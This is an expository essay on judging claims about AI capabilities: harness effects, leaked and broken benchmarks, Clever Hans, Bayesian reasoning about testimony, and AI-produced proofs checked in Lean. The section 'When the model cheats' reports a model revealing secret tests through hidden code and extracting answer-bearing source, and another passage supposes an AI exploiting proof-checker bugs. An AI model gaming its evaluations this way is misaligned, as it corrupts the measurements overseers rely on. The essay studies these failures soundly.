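Snell and colleagues tried to predict jumps using only models that hadn't made them yet. They took small models that still scored no better than chance on a task and gave them extra training on examples of that task (finetuning). The finetuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of development than models given only a few examples in a prompt, and the more examples they trained on, the earlier this happened. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern and extended it back to the few examples in a prompt. In some cases, they correctly predicted a jump in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

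If the computing power behind the largest models grew fourfold every year, predicting a jump one fourfold increase ahead would give about a year's warning. But Snell and colleagues checked their predictions on four benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump, which is easier than forecasting a jump nobody has seen.

A more recent method is to look inside the model for early signs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that were identical except for their random starting points, and recorded when each learned "induction", the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous word or symbol, formed first. The models developed this component in almost the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and it typically gave warning about 15%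 of the training run in advance.

Howe then built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. The component formed in all ten models that had been prevented from learning induction, so it gave a false alarm every time. A stricter signal, based on a combination of components, gave no false alarms. The approach has so far worked only in small models, and only for abilities whose internal building blocks researchers already know.

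Both methods also need somebody to name the ability in advance, so they could make jumps on known tests less surprising, but they can't help anyone anticipate an ability that nobody thought to test.

How much a jump should change a credence depends on whether mistakes per step are falling faster than usual. Suppose a model's success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 8% to 28%. If mistakes per step have halved as usual, the credence should hardly change. If the success rate had risen to 60% instead, mistakes per step would have fallen fivefold, and progress would have sped up. Sceptics can make the opposite error. Someone who saw the second generation in the table fail more than 99% of its 50-step tasks might well have predicted that success was decades away, when it was only three generations away.

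### Abilities that a test misses

Snell and colleagues' small models seemed incapable of a task when the researchers only prompted them, but did better than chance after some extra training. The training may have taught them part of the skill, and it is hard to distinguish teaching a model from uncovering what it could already do. Results can depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out an ability. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) therefore defines emergence as a property of the combination of a model, a task, a metric and a prompt. The same model may seem to gain or lose an ability when the prompt changes.

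In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The score puzzled the company because the same model had beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, Sol's score on the public set of puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

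OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score. But in September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways itself and also found a large difference. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

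| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores on the same benchmark and day were 62.7% and 99.9%. At low effort, one tester could have reported that Astra mostly fails at these games, and another that it has practically mastered them. The 99.9% result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

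The 62.7% is a valid result, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions and all the information it needs to solve each game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions, which are a bit like playing chess while forgetting everything between moves except what you wrote down. The first column shows how well a model manages its own notes, and the second shows whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

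The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because preserving a model's own reasoning doesn't give it any information about the puzzles. But TNW is right to object to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets did, including TNW itself. That nearly 13-fold improvement compares Astra, the new model, in the generous harness with Sol, the old one, in the strict harness. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement was eightfold. With each model's best reported score, it was less than threefold, though Sol's 38.3% came from the public puzzles and Astra's 99.9% from a less accessible set.

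A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the testers tried hard to bring the ability out. Suppose a typical set-up reveals an ability half the time when the model has it, and a model without the ability almost never passes. One failure then roughly halves the odds that the model has the ability. Failures in four substantially different set-ups would divide the odds by about 16, but four failures with the same test harness might count as only one.

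This point is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can explain away any failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. That excuse becomes much less plausible when many people have had good reason to look for a better prompt and none has found one.

### The horse that could do arithmetic

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that seemed able to add, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged no admission and seems to have believed in the horse completely. A commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery.

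In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he found the explanation by comparing tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody did. When he held up number cards, Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 problems right this way, and 29 out of 31 when the men repeated them knowing both numbers.

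Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Without realizing it, the questioners bent forward very slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

The earlier demonstrations gave almost no evidence that Hans could do arithmetic. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans was about equally likely to get it right whether he could add or was just watching the questioner's head. The likelihood ratio for each correct answer was therefore close to 1, and multiplying a thousand such ratios still gives about 1. The tests in which nobody knew the answer were decisive because the two explanations predicted very different results.

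Even fairly careful tests could mislead. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests with them, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% right in these doubtful cases and 24% right when he definitely hadn't seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as ones in which Hans saw nothing, so Hans appeared to be right about 53% of the time without seeing anyone, a result that would have been very impressive if true. In another series, Hans correctly gave the day of the week for 4 dates out of 14, but his keeper was present and knew those four answers.

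Researchers still make this kind of mistake. Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies pass peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

A language model may have already read the answers to a test. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and many tests use public material. A model that has seen a problem and its solution can answer it correctly without being able to solve a similar new problem.

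SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public projects, and companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests that check its solution. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024 but rejected it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of certain problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one human-written fix from only the problem's identification number.

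Many of the tests were faulty too. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for extra features that weren't in the instructions.

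Eighty-two problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a very good programmer with no inside knowledge might struggle to score above about 84%. The test's limits may explain at least part of why the best models' score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, a slowdown that could easily have looked like AI reaching its limits.

The two kinds of error also interacted, since leaked information helped a model pass faulty tests that made honest solutions fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

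OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that one as well. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Its more cautious count was 200 broken tasks out of 731. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of those may be lucky guesses about unstated requirements, and others may be incomplete solutions that passed because the tests checked too little.

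### When the model cheats

A test can also go wrong because the model finds a way around it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

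The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success overrates the model, since finding an answer key isn't the same as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate.

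METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That was sensible, because when a measurement is this unreliable, a credence should stay close to where the other evidence had put it. The cheating is still evidence of what Sol can do. Hans couldn't add, but he was extraordinarily good at reading people. Similarly, a model that can break into its own test has a skill worth knowing about, even if the test wasn't meant to measure it.

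### What a passed or failed test is worth

All these errors come down to two rates. One is how often a model with the ability passes the test, and the other is how often a model without it passes anyway. If we call these rates s and f, then:

likelihood ratio of a pass = s / f

likelihood ratio of a failure = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The rates in the table are illustrative. The last two columns start from a credence of 10% that the model has the ability.

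| Test | Passes with the ability (s) | Passes without it (f) | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 | 67% | 1% |
| Poor elicitation | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 53% | 6% |
| Leaked answers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 14% | 3% |
| Both faults | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 12% | 8% |

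Poor elicitation mainly makes failures less informative. A pass still multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 10, because a model without it would rarely pass, but a failure only about halves those odds. If the answers have leaked, a pass is almost worthless as evidence, but a failure is still fairly good evidence of inability, since the model failed even though it might have seen the answers. If a test has both faults, neither result should change anyone's mind much.

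The same arithmetic applies to a surprising failure. If someone is 95% sure that a model can do something and it fails the careful test, they should still be about 67% sure that it can. OpenAI reasonably suspected the harness when a model that could finish a Pokémon game scored 7.8% on simpler-looking puzzles.

But a company that looks for faults only when its scores are disappointing will get biased results. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that a model struggled to solve, so it was bound to find mostly faults that made models look worse than they are. If developers correct those faults without checking the passes as carefully, the corrected scores will be too high.

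## How to judge a report of an extraordinary capability

Most people will never carefully test an AI system themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe reports of other people's tests. David Hume wrote about a similar problem in the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry*, the book in which the Indian prince refuses to believe in frost.

### Hume and the extraordinary-evidence maxim

Suppose a witness says that a dead man has come back to life. Hume thought a wise person would ask which is less likely, that the man came back to life or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and reject that possibility. So we should believe in a miracle only if it would be even less likely for the testimony to be false.

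Bayes's rule makes the comparison exact. Let p be the credence that the event happened before anyone reported it, s the chance of such a report if it did happen, and f the chance of the same report if it didn't. The report is more likely to be true than false when:

p × s > (1 − p) × f

For a very unlikely event, 1 − p is almost 1, and s can't be more than 1, so f has to be smaller than p. If the event had a one in a million chance, the witness must be someone who would tell this story falsely less than once in a million times.

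Strong enough testimony could establish a miracle, because a small enough f can outweigh any p above zero. If Hume meant to deny this, as some readers think, he went too far. Several ordinary witnesses can together make f small enough even when none of them could alone. If three independent witnesses would each tell the story falsely one time in a hundred, all three would do so only one time in a million.

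In 1980 the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized a shorter version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." This is a fair summary of the inequality as long as "extraordinary evidence" means evidence that would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false. The evidence doesn't have to be spectacular, though many people read the phrase that way.

Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work after his death, answered Hume with a lottery example. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, and a newspaper misprints the winning number 1% of the time. Before the draw, ticket 4,823,176 had a one in ten million chance of winning. Yet a reader who sees that number in the paper should be about 99% sure that it won. The paper's mistakes could produce any of ten million numbers, so the chance that it would print this one by mistake is about one in a billion.

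A man in a pub who says he won the lottery is much less convincing than the newspaper, because people who lie about the lottery choose that story rather than a random one. If even one man in 10,000 would falsely claim to have won, the chance that this one is telling the truth is about 1 in 1,000. Reports of AI capabilities are more like the man's claim than the newspaper's report, because a company that wants to exaggerate will choose a famous problem.

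### An invented case

In a made-up example, a company announces that its model has solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Before the announcement, a reader would have given the model a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. The reader thinks the company is 20 times more likely to make the announcement if the claim is true than if it is false, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%.

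An outside team then checks the solution. Its check would pass 95% of correct solutions and 0.1% of incorrect ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 950. The odds become 19,000:999, and the reader should now be about 95% confident. (If the solution had failed the check, the odds would have gone back to about 1:999, as if the company had never said anything.)

The final credence depends almost entirely on how often the check passes false claims, here 0.1% of the time. If the check passed every correct solution instead of 95% of them, the credence would barely change. The table shows how the credence changes as the check passes more or fewer false claims.

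| Share of false claims that pass the check | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence after the announcement and a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.5 | 16% |
| 5% | 19 | 28% |
| 1% | 95 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 99.5% |

A team that uses the company's answer key, or checks only the examples the company picked, might belong in one of the top two rows, though many news stories would still call its work independent confirmation.

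### Mathematics from October 2025 to November 2026

AI companies made several startling claims about mathematics over these fourteen months, and outsiders could check them better than most claims about AI.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found correct answers in papers that were already published, rather than solving the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

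In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture Erdős made in 1946. That result held up, so anyone who had decided after October to ignore such announcements would have been wrong about this one.

On September 8, OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found that it doesn't. In some cases, the fluid's speed in the equations becomes infinite. The proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which the official problem statement allows. OpenAI had the result checked in Lean, a programming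 language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is under 1%, but most of the others have probably had few readers, so the real error rate might be much higher.

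On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. One extended the Kakeya conjecture, about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, from three dimensions to any number of dimensions. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released the AI's output for these two but kept secret the AI's 1,147-page proof of the third.

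The third result was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists (is mathematically sound) and has a "mass gap" (predicts no massless particles). OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who said on November 10 that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said that they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof.

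The committee accepted the submission with reservations. In their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, still objects to how OpenAI described the result. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. On his reading, OpenAI proved a result, but it isn't half of a Millennium problem. A reader can therefore be nearly certain of the theorem in the Lean code and still doubt the press release's description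 of it.

The last claim was the most famous. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function have real part 1/2, and it would reveal a lot about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

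The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, considers a solution for a prize only once it has been published and generally accepted, and at least two years have passed since publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The lack of recognition from Clay is therefore almost no evidence against a proof announced last month.

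Four of the five best-known claims held up as mathematics, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 would be absurdly low for the next such announcement. Laplace's rule of succession would put the probability that the next claim holds up at 5/7, or about 71%, though that figure shouldn't be taken very seriously because five famous cases are a small, hand-picked sample. Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on what we already know, so the sixth claim should require less evidence than the first.

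### What a Lean check establishes

Human checking has limits that Lean doesn't share. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which was finished in 2014.

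*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a large program translates what a person or an AI writes into very simple logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that the rules allow each step. The result doesn't depend on the author's reasons or honesty, or on whether the author was a person or a machine.

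Lean has had bugs, including one that could have let a false proof through, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit such a bug. Mathematicians guard against this by running the same proof through several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these kernels are written in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug.

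Extra kernels can't help if the formal statement is wrong, though. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, the conjecture would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, since it does establish the statement as written. Only a person who compared the definition with the usual meaning of "prime" would notice that Goldbach's conjecture was still unsolved.

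Checking a proof with more kernels can reduce the risk from kernel bugs, but not the risk that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose each of three kernels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bug that lets a particular false proof through. If the bugs are independent, the chance that all three let it through is one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 50 chance that the formal statement doesn't match the author's intent, that chance stays the same however many kernels check the proof.

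Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has verified a theorem. Does the formal statement correctly express the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? And does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Riemann proof did very well on all four. The statement was already in Mathlib, where number theorists had examined it, and Alpöge hadn't written it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. The Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem Alpöge's code had proved. They also ran several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

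The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some further checks were still running on November 22. By then Lean had accepted all 175,187 modules, and Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero, according to Xataka. The article also says the work covers a well-known family of generalizations, the Dirichlet functions, but doesn't automatically extend to wider classes of functions, so a headline saying Alpöge had proved "every version" of the hypothesis would be false.

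The formal statement was much more open to error for Yang–Mills than for the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line once the definitions are in place. Nobody had a standard Lean definition of what it means for a four-dimensional quantum theory to exist. Douglas and colleagues said that for a problem like this, the hard part is checking that the theorem proved is the one announced, and they did find a shortfall in the first version. Until the committee had done its work, "checked in Lean" was therefore considerably weaker evidence for Yang–Mills than for Riemann.

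For many of the 722 papers, nobody has yet done that work systematically. Buzzard, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from partway through the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI had said only that some Lean code went with each paper, and readers assumed that the code covered the main theorem.

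### When the code and the paper differ

A Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked the chatbot to translate this proof into Lean, it instead wrote a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

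They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The nearest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof is slightly different. For another estimate, about pressure, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

The answer to the Navier–Stokes problem may still be right. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains an error, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the code certifies one of them, and people still have to check the other in the usual way.

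Their paper also proves that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than problems computers are known to be unable to solve. Like the complexity argument about human-like behaviour, this theorem concerns all possible cases. People can still compare a particular paper with a particular piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

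The difference matters most to people who want to learn from a proof. A mathematician who uses a lemma from the paper may be relying on something nobody has verified. Someone who only wants to know whether AI can solve a problem of this difficulty can mostly ignore the difference.

### Who made the discovery

The GPT-5 episode of October 2025 shows that a report can be false even when the result it describes is correct. "An AI solved this problem" implies at least that the solution is right, that nobody had found it before, and that the AI did most of the work. Lean can check only that the solution is right.

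The Navier–Stokes proof led to a bitter dispute about the AI's share of the work. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said publicly that he and Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations, a related description of fluids, can blow up. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard about their progress and then used the same method on the full problem (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI denied this. Its mathematician Sebastien Bubeck said the company hadn't used the pair's prompts, models or proof, and that its model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method.

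According to Howlett, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to theirs, and Bubeck said the model found it over the weekend, which by Buckmaster's account was after the news reached OpenAI. This is some evidence for Buckmaster's allegation, but it isn't decisive, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach, and a model might have learned it from their work.

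If the AI was given even a small hint, the result could be much less impressive. Suppose there were 50 plausible ways to attack the problem, only one of which works, and 10,000 agents needed two days to explore each. Without a hint, the search would take about seven weeks on average. With a hint that identified the right approach, it would take two days. The theorem would be true either way, but only the longer search would show that the AI can choose a promising approach for itself.

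People also did much of the groundwork for Yang–Mills. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Douglas and colleagues found that it doesn't properly credit the earlier work. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that with ten Balabans, mathematicians would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI did an enormous amount of difficult work on a plan someone else had made. Being able to do that is still remarkable, because no human had managed it in more than thirty years.

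Alpöge gave an unusually frank account of the Riemann proof. He said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also admitted that he published the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He works for the company that makes Claude, so there is reason to be cautious about how he divides the credit. But he gives a mathematician an essential part, which he would probably have left out if he were only advertising Claude.

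Disputes of this kind are harder to settle outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude.

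The Copenhagen group's account greatly weakens the report as evidence that Claude can make discoveries by itself, though it doesn't cast doubt on the enzymes. If Claude had been given nothing, an AI with real scientific insight would be perhaps ten times as likely to find a new enzyme system as one without it. If Claude had been given four years of someone else's findings, the ratio might be 1.5. Both numbers are guesses. A reader who began 20% confident that Claude has such insight would move to 71% in the first case and 27% in the second. "Helped discover" is consistent with both cases, so the reader can't tell from the announcement's wording which ratio to use.

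### What a proof shows about other kinds of work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt at a problem, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. There is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and the proof checker Lean will accept any correct proof and reject the rest.

Suppose the same AI proposes 10,000 drugs, only one of which works, and the only affordable test passes 5% of the useless ones. About 500 useless drugs will pass alongside the good one, and finding it then takes about 500 expensive trials. The AI is as good at having ideas in both cases, but its ideas are worth much less in medicine because it costs so much to find the one that works.

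According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala thinks the Yang–Mills case shows that language models can carry out long and technically difficult arguments when they have a fixed target and written criteria for success. A theory of quantum gravity is different because physicists haven't agreed on what there is to prove, and would first have to choose the right principles.

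Witten also guessed that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off", though he first said that he might sound foolish. The AI could build on Balaban's work to show that Yang–Mills theory exists, but he sees nothing similar to build on for the mass gap. Ten days after the committee accepted the existence proof, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. International Business Times notes that many experts had spent little time on that problem because they saw no clear path to a solution. Evidently, an AI can sometimes solve a problem even when experts see no clear path, at least when a mathematician directs it.

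The proofs do count heavily against the popular view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who believed this in 2025 and gave AI a 1% chance of contributing to such a proof by 2027 should now be much less confident in that view.

These results are much weaker evidence that AI can do everything else researchers do. A person who expects AI to improve quickly on checkable problems but stall on judgement should have expected progress like that of 2026, though not quite as much. In the same month as the Riemann proof, METR's staff reported that they had found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The likelihood ratio of about 5 for measured progress, used in estimating the chance of AGI by 2036, already includes rapid gains on checkable work. Multiplying by another large number for each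 famous theorem would count those gains again.

A correct proof may also have little effect on the science it concerns, and it can't show that nature follows the equations. Mint reports that Witten called the Yang–Mills result a very important milestone but doubted that it would affect how physicists work, because the theory's predictions match experiments so well that they already trusted it.

### Questions to ask about the next report

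**Who checked it?** A check is more convincing if the checkers were free to reject the claim and had all the material. OpenAI chose the Yang–Mills committee, which is a reason for suspicion, but the committee then publicly criticized the formal theorem and the credits, which it probably wouldn't have done if OpenAI controlled it. The committee's critics fairly complained about access, because for two weeks outsiders had neither the code nor the proof and could judge the claim only by OpenAI's word and the reputations of five physicists.

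Releasing the code made Alpöge's claim easier to believe even before anyone had run it. Strangers would have discovered a bluff within days, so someone who was bluffing would have been unlikely to release it. He could still have been mistaken, and a reader with no decision to make that weekend lost nothing by waiting until Saturday, when the result of the check came out.

**What did they check it against?** The best standard is one somebody else wrote before the result existed, like Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A standard the company wrote afterwards needs its own check. Checking a benchmark score includes finding out whether the model had seen the answers. Checking a discovery includes searching the literature, which would have ruled out the Erdős claim before Weil posted it.

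**How much did people help?** Agents may be called "autonomous" even when people chose the problem, divided it into easier steps, suggested the method and restarted the search when it failed. A useful report would include who did each of these, the first prompt and the later ones, and what the model had read. When a report includes none of this, a reader can reasonably assume that people did more than the headline suggests, since companies have good reason to mention how little people helped.

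**How many failures went unreported?** Failed attempts matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what an AI can do. If OpenAI's 722 papers came from 1,000 problems, its model solves most of what it tries, but if they came from 100,000, it solves fewer than one in a hundred. Failures don't make a valid proof any less valid, even if an AI fails a million times before proving the Riemann hypothesis.

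When a claim can't be checked perfectly, unreported failures also make the claim itself less likely to be true. Suppose a company tests 200 ideas for new materials, none of which works, and each has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck. There is an 87% chance that at least one will pass. A press release about that one could be accurate in every detail, but a reader who didn't know about the other 199 would think the chance of a fluke was 1 in 100.

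## What humility allows: extreme numbers, ranges and refusing to give a number

In 2015 an online calculator let people work out how much they should worry about AI by entering their own probabilities. The lowest probability they could choose for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%. Some of Scott Alexander's readers complained that this was far too high, and one put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

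### A million similar statements

Alexander replied with a test. Someone whose one-in-a-million claims are well calibrated can make a million such claims and expect to be wrong about once. He asked readers to imagine writing a million predictions about what technology won't do in the next hundred years. At one a minute, eight hours a day, this would take almost six years, and only one of the predictions could turn out to be false.

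He also suggested looking for ways the unlikely thing could happen. Someone might give a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that those people would then build human-level AI this century. That route alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is a hundred times the estimate of the reader who said one in a million.

Tiny probabilities are sometimes justified. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning, because the rules fix the number of tickets and each is equally likely to be drawn. But giving such a number also requires confidence that the model fits the situation. Alexander mentions a group of bankers who calculated that their trading strategy had a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. The financial crisis ruined the strategy the next year,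 in 2007.

None of the arguments that human-level AI is impossible is nearly as firm as the conservation of energy. They therefore don't justify treating "nobody will build human-level AI this century" like "nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine" rather than like an ordinary prediction about technology.

### What the experiments found

To show how badly people handle extreme confidence, Alexander cites experiments with general-knowledge questions. People who said they were 99% sure of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who claimed only a one in a million chance of being wrong were wrong about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times too often. (Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a well-known series of experiments on this kind of confidence in 1977.)

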